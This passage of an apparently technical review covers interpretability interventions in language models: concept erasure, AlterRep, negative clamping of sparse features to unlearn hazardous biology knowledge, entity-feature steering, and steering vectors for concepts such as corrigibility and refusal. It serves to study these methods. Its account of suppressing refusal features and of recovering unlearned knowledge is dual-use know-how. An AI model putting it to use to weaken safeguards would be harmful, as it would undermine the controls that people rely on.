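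Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection uses the difference between a class's average activation and the average of all other classes. LEACE is proven to remove all linear information about the property. Erasing detailed part of speech left accuracy at 65.4 percent with mean projection and 71.0 percent with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94 percent. The effect is much smaller than INLP's but easier to attribute to the property. Most of the damage in the INLP test probably came from removing other information.

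### Moving an activation across the boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method of replacement called AlterRep. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the INLP directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Erasure leaves

h_N = h − Σ(h·wᵢ)wᵢ

AlterRep keeps h_N and adds a signal for whichever value the experimenter chooses:

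- h⁺ = h_N + α Σ|h·wᵢ|wᵢ
- h⁻ = h_N − α Σ|h·wᵢ|wᵢ

The strength α is positive, and setting it to 0 would give erasure. At α = 1, an activation on the wrong side of the boundary moves to its mirror image, and one already on the chosen side doesn't move. The table shows this for two activations and a single direction, w = (0.6, 0.8). The sign of the score, h·w, shows which side of the boundary h is on.

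| Operation | First activation | Score | Second activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Erase | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Push to the negative side, α = 1 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Push to the positive side, α = 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 |
| Push to the negative side, α = 4 | (−4, −7) | −8 | (−0.8, −4.4) | −4 |

Reflection would make the two activations switch sides, whereas AlterRep puts both on the same side. At α = 4, the first activation's score is four times its original size, which may be well outside the natural range.

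### Verbs after a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT knows where a relative clause ends. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT treated "is" as part of the clause, the verb should agree with "officers" and become "are".

They trained the probes to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, so the probes were unlikely to pick up singular or plural agreement. The control sentences contained the same words in a similar order but no relative clause, as in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". This made it harder for the probes to succeed by recognising particular words.

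The test sentences had the main verb hidden. The researchers altered the activation at the hidden word in one layer at a time, using eight directions and α = 4. They then measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". They made three predictions:

1. Where the two nouns differ in number, marking the verb as inside the clause should raise the error, and marking it as outside should lower it.
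2. Where the nouns agree in number, or the sentence has no relative clause, neither change should matter.
3. Directions learned from one type of relative clause should also work on other types.

The results in BERT-base partly matched the first prediction in layers 5 to 8 of 12. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, but marking it as outside lowered the error by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars. The error started at only about 8 percent, so it had little room to fall. On sentences where BERT had initially preferred the wrong verb, marking the verb as outside lowered the error by up to 16 points.

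The other predictions held up better. Sentences without conflicting nouns showed no significant change, and directions from other clause types had the same kind of effect, but smaller. Changes along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Probes could detect the clause boundary with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer after the word embeddings, but only changes to the middle layers affected the verb as predicted. BERT-large behaved similarly. Three of the four smaller models showed only the rise in error, and the smallest showed no such effect.

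Lost information could also explain the 14-point rise. If BERT lost track of the clause boundary, it could not identify which noun the verb should agree with, and an error of 8 percent would rise towards 50. On the sentences it initially got wrong, the same loss would lower the error towards 50. Lost information can't easily explain why one change raised the error and the opposite change lowered it on the same set of sentences, but the fall there was only 2 points. The experiment did not include erasure on these sentences, which would have shown how far the error moves when the information is only missing.

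### Reversal as a harder test than damage

Almost any disturbance can make a model perform worse, so performance can easily fall for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. A directional prediction specifies which sentences the model will answer differently and which wrong answer it will give. With two possible answers, general damage tends to lower accuracy towards 50 percent. Accuracy close to zero is much less likely to occur by accident, because the model must still distinguish the two kinds of sentence to answer nearly all of them wrongly.

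In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) subtract α(h·b)b from the activation h for each direction b that encodes number. Setting α = 1 erases the number signal, and α = 2 reverses its sign. Their strongest results used α = 5, which reverses the signal and makes it four times its original size.

Before the change, BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7 percent of the time. Changing every token position in layer 8 made it choose the wrong verb 84.6 percent of the time. Changing only the subject's position reduced accuracy to 57.5 percent, which alone could have resulted from general damage to the model. In sentences such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", changing only the subject had no effect, because "admires" also shows that the author is singular. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen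 applied the change to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted these words as well as before, whereas the same change along random directions multiplied perplexity by about 53.

They tested α at 2, 3 and 5 but not at 1, so their results can't be compared with erasure either. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tested both interventions in six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each model, a single direction in a late layer controlled agreement. Schiffman measured how often a model favoured plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

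Keeping only this direction left the score at 0.91 or above. Reflecting activations along it brought the score to 0.10 or below. After "The key next to the cabinets", reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Removing the direction brought the score to 0.25 or below in every model, lower than the 0.5 that might have been expected.

Something else in the activations must therefore have been favouring the wrong verb. Suppose the direction adds 4 to the right verb's lead over the wrong one, and everything else subtracts 1. The lead is 3 normally, −1 after removal and −5 after reflection, so both interventions reverse the choice. The opposing signal might come from a nearby noun such as "cabinets", or from components that lower the score of the likely answer, as the copy-suppression head does. Erasing a property can therefore make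 a model prefer the wrong answer instead of leaving it with no preference.

Schiffman found the opposite pattern when the same models had to choose between "Mary" and "John". Reflecting a small set of directions at the final token reversed the chosen name, but removing them left the behaviour largely intact. As with components A and B in the earlier yes-or-no example, other routes can preserve the answer without these directions but can't outweigh a reversed signal. Reflection alone would therefore exaggerate how much the answer depends on the final token. Also removing a second set of directions, at the repeated name, lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69.

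### Scoring the two kinds of intervention

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares the activations that erasure and replacement produce in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. The interventions were meant to change whether the subject was singular or plural without changing the grammatical number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

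They judged each intervention with validation probes, which are classifiers trained separately from those used to make the change. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property. Suppose a probe assigns probability p to "plural" afterwards. For a property with two values,

- completeness of replacement with "plural" = p
- completeness of erasure = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Erasure therefore scores 1 only if the probe gives every value of the property equal probability. Selectivity measures how little the other property changed. It is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the probe's probabilities for that property to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

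The comparison included two erasure methods, INLP and RLACE. RLACE looks for the projection after which a competing classifier predicts the property least accurately. AlterRep and three gradient-based methods replace the property with its opposite. The gradient-based methods adjust an activation, within a fixed limit, to make a non-linear probe predict the opposite value. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer at its most reliable setting.

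| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replacement | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | replacement, gradient-based | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | replacement, gradient-based | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | replacement, gradient-based | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | erasure | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | erasure | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

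AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers and had similar selectivity. They differed in reliability almost entirely because they differed in completeness, so Canby and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice between replacing and erasing. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based methods were the most reliable, and the erasure methods came last in nearly every layer.

### Whether the scores favour replacement

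Canby and colleagues say that their evaluation favours neither erasure nor replacement because both are tested with the same probes and data, but the two have different targets. Pushing an activation further past the boundary usually makes the probe more certain, which can only raise the score for replacement. Erasure has to produce one exact probability, and it loses points for going above or below it. If the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, a replacement aiming for "plural" scores 0.9, while erasure scores 0.2.

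The choice of 0.5 as the target for erasure is also debatable. In the test data, 69.8 percent of subjects were singular, so a probe with no information about the subject could reasonably assign "singular" a probability of 0.698. Erasure would then have a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.198 = 0.604 even if it had removed everything. Canby and colleagues defend an even split by arguing that a fully erased activation shouldn't favour either value, and that neither the probe nor BERT was trained on such activations. The target alone does not explain why INLP is less reliable than AlterRep, though. With a completeness of 0.604 and its actual selectivity, INLP would have a reliability of about 0.68, still well below AlterRep's 0.835.

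A deeper problem is that the probes were not trained on erased activations. The subject of an English sentence can be "boy" or "boys", but never a noun with no number. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may respond erratically to erased activations for this reason, and they regard this as a flaw in the idea of erasure itself. BERT's later layers were not trained on erased activations either, so the low score is a reason to suspect that they might also respond erratically, but it is weaker evidence that information about the subject survived.

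Some information probably survived, since INLP removes only what linear classifiers can find and the validation probes were non-linear. With linear validation probes, the erasure methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

AlterRep achieves perfect completeness without removing this leftover information. Its formula keeps h_N, which is exactly what INLP leaves behind, and adds a signal for the chosen value. A score of 1 therefore shows that the new signal outweighs whatever remains of the old one. This is enough to test whether the signal can control the verb, but not to show what BERT would do without any information about number.

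If BERT relies on the subject's number to choose a verb, perfectly replacing that number with its opposite should bring accuracy close to zero, while perfectly erasing it should bring accuracy only to about 50 percent. Replacement would therefore have the larger effect even if both methods worked perfectly. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6 percent of the time, and AlterRep, which replaces the number, lowered accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points at most settings. Canby and colleagues found that more reliable interventions generally had larger effects, and take this as support for their measure, but a larger effect from replacement than from erasure doesn't by itself show that replacement is more reliable.

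### Adding and subtracting "not"

Replacement can also work across languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied negation in six open models translating sentences from English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. They used sentence pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they averaged the difference in activations over 150 pairs to get a direction for negation.

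During translation, they added a multiple of this direction to the tokens of an affirmative sentence, or subtracted it from those of a negative one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the translation reversed the sentence's meaning, stayed in the right language, avoided repetitive nonsense and kept the rest of the content. They chose the layer and strength on one set of sentences and tested them on another. The table gives the percentage of successes for adding negation, then for subtracting it.

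| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 75 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |
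| Random direction, highest rate in any model | 0 / 4 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 8 |

The last row shows why it helps to test both addition and removal. Random directions of the same length never added a negation but occasionally removed one. General disruption can make a model lose a "not", whereas inserting one in the right place takes a more specific signal. Successful addition is therefore slightly stronger evidence than successful removal, although both rates are far above the control.

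The English direction also worked on the other three languages, adding negation in 48 to 100 percent of cases and removing it in 77 to 99 percent, depending on the model and language. The direction seems to represent more than the word "not". Nguyen and colleagues found 44 cases where a model had translated a Chinese negative with a word such as "unwilling" or "rarely". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68 percent of these cases, for example by turning "unwilling" into "want".

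The strengths were 2, 4 or 6 times the average difference in activation between a negative sentence and its affirmative partner. At the position where the researchers measured that difference, subtracting it once would turn the average negative activation into the average affirmative one. The interventions were at least twice that strong and changed the activations at every token in the source sentence. Subtracting the direction also differs from erasing it, because a large enough subtraction supplies a signal for the affirmative. The success rates therefore show that the direction can control whether a translation is negative, but not that the models need it to translate "not" correctly.

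## Sparse features pushed below zero or far above their usual values

A sparse feature's strength is never negative, so any value below zero is outside its natural range. Researchers who want to suppress what a feature represents often set it to a negative value anyway, because setting it to zero can have little effect.

### Making a model fail biology questions

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used negative feature values for unlearning, which means making a trained model lose some of its knowledge while keeping the rest. They worked with two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. They started with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Because random guessing would get about a quarter of these right, they kept only the questions that each model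 answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B.

Wherever a chosen feature was active, they replaced its strength f with a fixed value −c. If d is the feature's direction, this changes the activations from h to

h − (f + c)d

Setting c to 0 zeroes the feature. Where the feature was inactive, they left it alone.

They first tried this on Gemma 2B with a single feature that is active on biology text, and a single question.

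| Value of the feature | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the right answer keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | very little |
| −10 to −15 | the right answer's probability and logit begin to fall |
| −18 to −20 | one wrong answer reaches a probability above 0.99 |

The answer stayed the same at feature values below −20, but loss on ordinary web text rose by several orders of magnitude from a very small starting value. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed roughly steady down to −30.

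The feature's highest strength on the benchmark's text was 10.9. Setting it to −20 from there moves it 30.9, about three times as far as zeroing does. If later layers responded in proportion, zeroing would have about a third of the effect, and the right answer's logit would fall steadily from the start as the feature's value was lowered. The logit began to fall only at about −10, so a strongly negative value has an effect that zeroing doesn't.

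Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. The zeroing test they cite covers only one feature and one question, so it can't show how often zeroing fails.

For Gemma 2 2B, they chose features that were common in hazardous biology text and rare in Wikipedia articles, and pushed 10, 20 or 50 of them below zero at once. They compared the results with RMU, a method that retrains the model so that its activations on hazardous text are scrambled. Both methods could make the model fail a similar share of the biology questions. Pushing features below zero harmed answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary text less.

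### Lost knowledge or a disrupted answer

The model still answered correctly with the feature at zero, so the wrong answer at −20 must come from the negative value itself rather than the feature's absence. Other components may carry the same knowledge, and the negative value may outweigh them, as negating A outweighed B in the earlier yes-or-no example. Or the negative value may be so unusual that later layers can't process the question properly.

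The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether clamping the feature removed the model's knowledge or added false information. The model gave a wrong option a probability of more than 99 percent, which suggests false information, because a model that had only lost the knowledge should give each option about 25 percent. But a model that doesn't know the answer may also favour one letter. The RMU version of Gemma 2B, for example, picked option A on 62 percent of questions. When Farrell and colleagues reordered the options, the model with the clamped feature was right in 5 of the 24 orders, close to the 6 expected from guessing.

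Some of the lost accuracy may not have come from biology knowledge. The longest option is correct in 42 percent of the benchmark's questions. For 39 of the 172 questions, Gemma 2B could pick the correct option without seeing the question, regardless of the order of the options.

To test whether disruption alone could explain the forgetting, Farrell and colleagues still intervened when the biology features activated, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less forgetting and more damage to ordinary text, so the particular directions mattered. In the original Gemma 2B, where they also ran the single-feature test, random directions worked about as well as the biology features' own, so disruption is enough to explain the forgetting in that model.

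In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) describe one version of their method in which biology features only determine when to intervene. The intervention then sets a different feature, which an automated labelling system had associated with refusing requests, to −500. They tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B on all 1,273 biology questions and on four unrelated subjects.

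| Method | Biology accuracy | Accuracy on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five biology features set to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| One refusal feature set to −500, triggered by ten biology features | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Pushing the refusal feature caused the most forgetting, bringing accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A refusal feature seems unlikely to carry the biology knowledge. If its label is right, a negative value should also make the model more willing to answer, so refusals don't explain the result either. The push most likely disrupted the model whenever biology came up. This model kept producing gibberish when the researchers searched for extra text that would force it to give one particular answer. The last two rows are only roughly comparable, though, because the refusal version used a stronger push and more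 triggers.

### Why unrelated knowledge survives

When an intervention is applied only where a feature is active, small side effects mostly show that this condition kept it off unrelated inputs. They are often taken as a sign that the intervention removed only its target, but if a biology feature is inactive on a history question, the model runs normally on that question no matter how much damage the push would have done.

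Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got better results by changing the rule for when to intervene. They calculated the share of tokens in a text on which at least one of the chosen biology features was active. They intervened only when that share was higher than in 95 percent of ordinary texts, and then set all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where the features had been inactive.

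They scored Gemma 2 2B on the 522 questions it had reliably answered, and compared methods at settings that kept general accuracy to at least 99 percent of its original level. With their method, the model answered 29.6 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 50.0 percent for RMU and 59.2 percent for Farrell and colleagues' method. When they dropped the test for the whole text and pushed features wherever they were active, values below −100 still caused forgetting but also lowered general accuracy, so a push of that size harms other knowledge when it is triggered on the wrong text.

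Their reason for choosing particular features also concerns a different intervention, setting a feature to zero. They show that, if the output responds linearly, the average effect of zeroing a feature is proportional to the square of its strength. The assumption covers only values between zero and the feature's ordinary strength, so we can't use the result to predict what happens at −500.

A more direct test of specificity would push the biology features during questions on every subject. If only the biology answers got worse, the features' directions would have to be tied to biology knowledge. If history answers got worse by the same amount, the push would be a general disruption that only the trigger had confined to biology.

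Negative clamping has become a standard way to compare sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) tries many settings for each autoencoder and records the lowest biology accuracy among the settings that keep general accuracy above 0.99. A good score can come from features that detect hazardous text precisely, directions that disrupt the model effectively, or both.

Even a successful push doesn't change the model's weights, and *CRISP* (2025) notes that the underlying knowledge therefore remains intact. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), increasing the push from −200 to −400 made a model fail more questions about cyberattacks but also made it less useful. Carefully written prompts could still recover the answers, so the push had not destroyed the knowledge.

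Pushing features in either direction can also have little effect on behaviour. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned a behaviour from training texts that warned against it. Zeroing four features that were unusually active in the relevant contexts left the behaviour at 88 percent, and multiplying them by two or five made no significant difference. The author attributes this to redundant routes. Further training with the same features held at zero reduced the behaviour to 0 percent, but training changes the weights, so this result doesn't show that the original model used those features.

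### Interventions with a more specific prediction

Setting a feature to a negative value gives better evidence when the experimenter predicts what the model will do, not only that it will fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used features from a network similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. The features suggested that the model takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

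Setting the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal strength weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model named the capitals of other states instead. General disruption would probably have weakened both groups of features. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The test shows that later parts of the model use these features as information about which state is meant. It doesn't measure how much of the answer normally depends on them, because the negative values are outside the natural range.

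The same study tested interventions at different tokens. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the planned last word appeared at the line break before the second line. Suppressing these features and activating those for another word changed the ending when done at that line break, but equally strong interventions at other tokens had no effect.

Another option is to use sparse features only to locate a concept, then replace the activations there with natural ones. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compared this with negative multipliers as a way to stop image generators from drawing particular objects. With typical multipliers, 19 to 84 percent of activation values fell outside the model's original range, depending on the method. Their replacement method copied activations from parts of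 the image without the object into the parts with it.

| Autoencoder method | Object erased: negative multiplier | Object erased: natural replacement | Images with artefacts: negative multiplier | Images with artefacts: natural replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 94.0% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 13.9% | 14.4% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

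Natural replacement erased objects about as well or better, with far fewer artefacts such as grey patches. The unusual values therefore caused most of the visible damage and weren't needed to erase the objects. But natural replacement doesn't isolate the feature, because it swaps everything the model represents at each location. With SAeUron, it also had to include neighbouring locations, because replacing only the locations where the features were active erased the object in 49 percent of images instead of 85.

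### Steering with the unknown-entity feature

Researchers also push features far above their usual values. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they searched for a sparse feature that was active much more often on unknown entities than on known ones in all four categories.

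With this unknown-entity feature's direction added to its activations, at about twice the activations' own length, the chat version of the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding a known-entity feature's direction could have the opposite effect, such as making the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

A feature may track a concept, and pushing it may control a behaviour, without the model relying on it in ordinary operation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate these two weaker claims from the claim that the model uses the unknown-entity feature to decide when to abstain, meaning to give no answer because it lacks the knowledge. Tracking a concept doesn't guarantee control either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found directions in four models that separated real from invented entities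 perfectly but barely changed the models' behaviour.

Che and Li first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention rose from 33 to 79 percent, so steering the feature does control abstention. But steering raised the feature to a typical value of about 118, whereas its median on comparable questions without steering was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7.

They then tested two values of the feature on 400 new questions, setting it only at the last token of the entity's name. One was 15.5, at about the 95th percentile of the feature's natural values. The other was the extreme value that steering had produced.

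| Feature's value | Abstention | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% | |
| 15.5 | 38.5% | +1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8 | 49.0% | +12.0 |

Che and Li point out that only the extreme value clearly changed the behaviour, but the results also fit a response proportional to the change in the feature's value. Going from the median of 4.8 to 15.5 covers about a tenth of the distance to 117.8, so a proportional response would produce about a tenth of the 12-point effect, or 1.2 points, which is close to the observed 1.5. The model therefore need not respond differently once the feature leaves its natural range. Either way, the feature's ordinary variation at this token has little influence on whether the model abstains.

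The extreme value, applied at one token of the entity's name, also had a much smaller effect than steering every token from the name to the end of the prompt (12 points versus 46). Most of the steering effect therefore seems to depend on the later tokens, where the single-token test did not intervene.

Che and Li also tested the known-entity feature with 500 pairs of questions. Each pair referred to the same thing, once by a common name and once by a rare one, such as a video game's full title and its initials. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the advantage was present at that token. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. To check that ordinary values can have an effect, they also set a direction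 for refusing instructions to an ordinary value, which clearly changed how often the model refused.

### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

To measure how much a component contributes at its natural values, Che and Li pair each question about a known entity, c₀, with a question of the same type about an unknown entity, c₁. The component takes the value Z₀ on the first and Z₁ on the second. Y(c, Z) is the abstention rate on questions c with the component set to Z. The natural difference in behaviour is

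Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation and removal are then fractions of that difference:

- installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] ÷ Δ
- removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] ÷ Δ

An installation score of 1 means that the component's value alone produces the whole difference, and a removal score of 1 means that the difference disappears without it.

Downstream rescue starts with a change in an earlier layer that alters both the component and the behaviour. The experimenter leaves that change in place and restores only the component to its natural value. If Y_E is the abstention rate after the earlier change and Y_R the rate after the restoration,

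rescue = (Y_R − Y_E) ÷ [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_E]

This is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back.

One component tested was a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, calculated as the difference between average activations on unknown and known entities. Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference (Δ) of 179 questions. Installing the unknown entities' values raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, which gives (280 − 120) ÷ 179 = 0.89. Installing the known entities' values lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 287, so removal is (299 − 287) ÷ 179 = 0.07. An earlier change had lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised them to 262, so rescue is 13 ÷ 50 = 0.26.

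They ran the same tests on a similar direction in Gemma 2 2B, on the two sparse features, and on a set of 147 sparse features for subject-verb agreement in the very small model Pythia-70M. For agreement, the pairs were phrases like "The nurses" and "The nurse", and they measured the behaviour as the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets.

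| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not tested |
| Direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
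| Agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

### What the scores allow one to conclude

The unknown-entity feature's scores give no good evidence that its natural values cause abstention or that abstention depends on them. The scores rule out a dominant role at this token but not a modest one, since the intervals reach 0.34 and 0.29. With 148 pairs, the installation score of 0.12 amounts to a net change of five answers.

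A result from Ferrando and colleagues gives another reason not to dismiss the feature's direction. They altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is compatible with the removal score of 0.07 because the two interventions differ in scope. Che and Li's removal lowered the feature by 4.6 units on average, at one token in one layer, and later layers could still write along the same direction. Ferrando and colleagues blocked the direction everywhere, which also removed whatever other features contributed along it. The direction can therefore affect refusals even if this feature's value at the entity's name has little effect on them.

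An OR gate would produce the Llama direction's pattern of high installation and low removal. Its value is nearly enough to make the model abstain on a known entity, but the model abstains on an unknown entity almost as often without it. Other components may already carry the same information, or later ones may make up for its loss through self-repair. Che and Li therefore caution that compensation could make the removal score, and the weak rescue in both models, understate what the directions contribute. The removal score of 0.07 is evidence that abstention hardly depends on the direction at this token when the rest of the model can compensate, but not that the model ignores the direction.

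The Gemma direction has the opposite pattern, as a component of an AND gate would. Replacing its value removes 61 percent of the difference in abstention, so the model depends on it. Installing the value produces only 27 percent of the difference, so abstention must also need something else that differs between known and unknown entities. The low rescue score doesn't contradict the removal score, because the earlier change affected the model by many routes and restoring one component can't undo its effects through the others.

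Redundancy or a joint requirement can hide a component's use in one of the tests, so Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores. This gives 0.61 for the Gemma direction and 0.26 for the Llama direction. For the two sparse features it gives only a lower limit, because rescue might have scored higher than removal.

The agreement features score highly on all three tests, as expected if the model carries the subject's number mainly through them. Random sets of the same size and similar activity changed the verb logits by at most 0.65, compared with a natural difference of 7.32. However, the comparison with the entity features is unequal. The 147 agreement features cover the output of all six layers at the last token before the verb, so later layers have little chance to compensate. The entity tests changed one feature or direction at one layer, with many layers after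 it. Singular and plural phrases also differ in only one respect, whereas two entities differ in many. The rescue score of 0.88 concerns a small effect, because the earlier change had shifted the verb logits by only 1.21.

### Writing the same value in different ways

Setting a sparse feature to a chosen value is complicated because the sparse autoencoder's encoder measures the feature's strength along one direction, while its decoder uses another to rebuild the activations. For the unknown-entity feature, adding one unit of the decoder's direction raises the encoder's measurement by about 0.28. Che and Li therefore had to add about 3.5 units to raise the measurement by 1, and steering with a strength of 400 raised it by about 113.

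Two changes can therefore produce the same reading but affect later layers differently. Suppose the encoder's reading is 0.6 times the first coordinate of the activations plus 0.8 times the second, and that later layers use only the first coordinate. Adding either (1.67, 0) or (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the reading by 1, but the first change has nearly three times as much effect on the later layers.

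Che and Li found such a difference with the agreement features. One method added the features' decoder directions in proportion to the requested change in strength. Because these directions overlap, the strengths that the encoder computed from the altered activations differed somewhat from the requested ones. The other method searched for a change that made the encoder's values match the requested ones almost exactly.

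| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add decoder directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Match the encoder's readings | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Matched readings were more exact than the decoder directions but reproduced the behaviour less well in two of the three tests. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's readings, and the two methods change it differently. After installation, both methods gave the intended verb preference in about 99 percent of pairs, so counting preferences alone would have hidden the difference. The average error in the logit difference was 0.60 with the decoder directions and 1.48 with matched readings.

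## Directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added

The known-entity and unknown-entity features tracked a concept, but their ordinary values had little influence on behaviour. A direction can also track a concept well yet weaken that concept in the output when added. An experimenter who finds that a component has a large effect therefore still has to check whether it promotes or opposes the behaviour.

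### Inverted steering vectors

A steering vector is often the difference between the average activations on texts that show a concept (m₊) and on texts that don't (m₋):

v = m₊ − m₋

Researchers add αv to the activations. A positive strength α should promote the concept, and a negative one should suppress it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found attention heads where the opposite happens. They call v an inverted steering vector if it meets three conditions:

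- **Discrimination.** The dot product of v with the head's output is reliably higher on texts that show the concept. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give 0.5.
- **Effect size.** The highest average concept score at any strength from zero downwards is well above the lowest at any strength from zero upwards.
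- **Monotonic response.** The concept score falls fairly steadily as α rises. The measure is the rank correlation between the two, which is −1 if the score falls at every step.

The last two conditions apply only at steering strengths where the model still gives usable answers. Effect size alone would not be enough, because it can be positive even when subtracting v doesn't promote the concept. For example, if the score is 0.5 without steering and 0.3 at both extremes, the effect size is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The rank correlation excludes this case because it is close to zero.

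Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. They steered one head at a time on multiple-choice questions, at more than 40 strengths. All 15 combinations of model and concept had inverted vectors. They also looked for one example in each of Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

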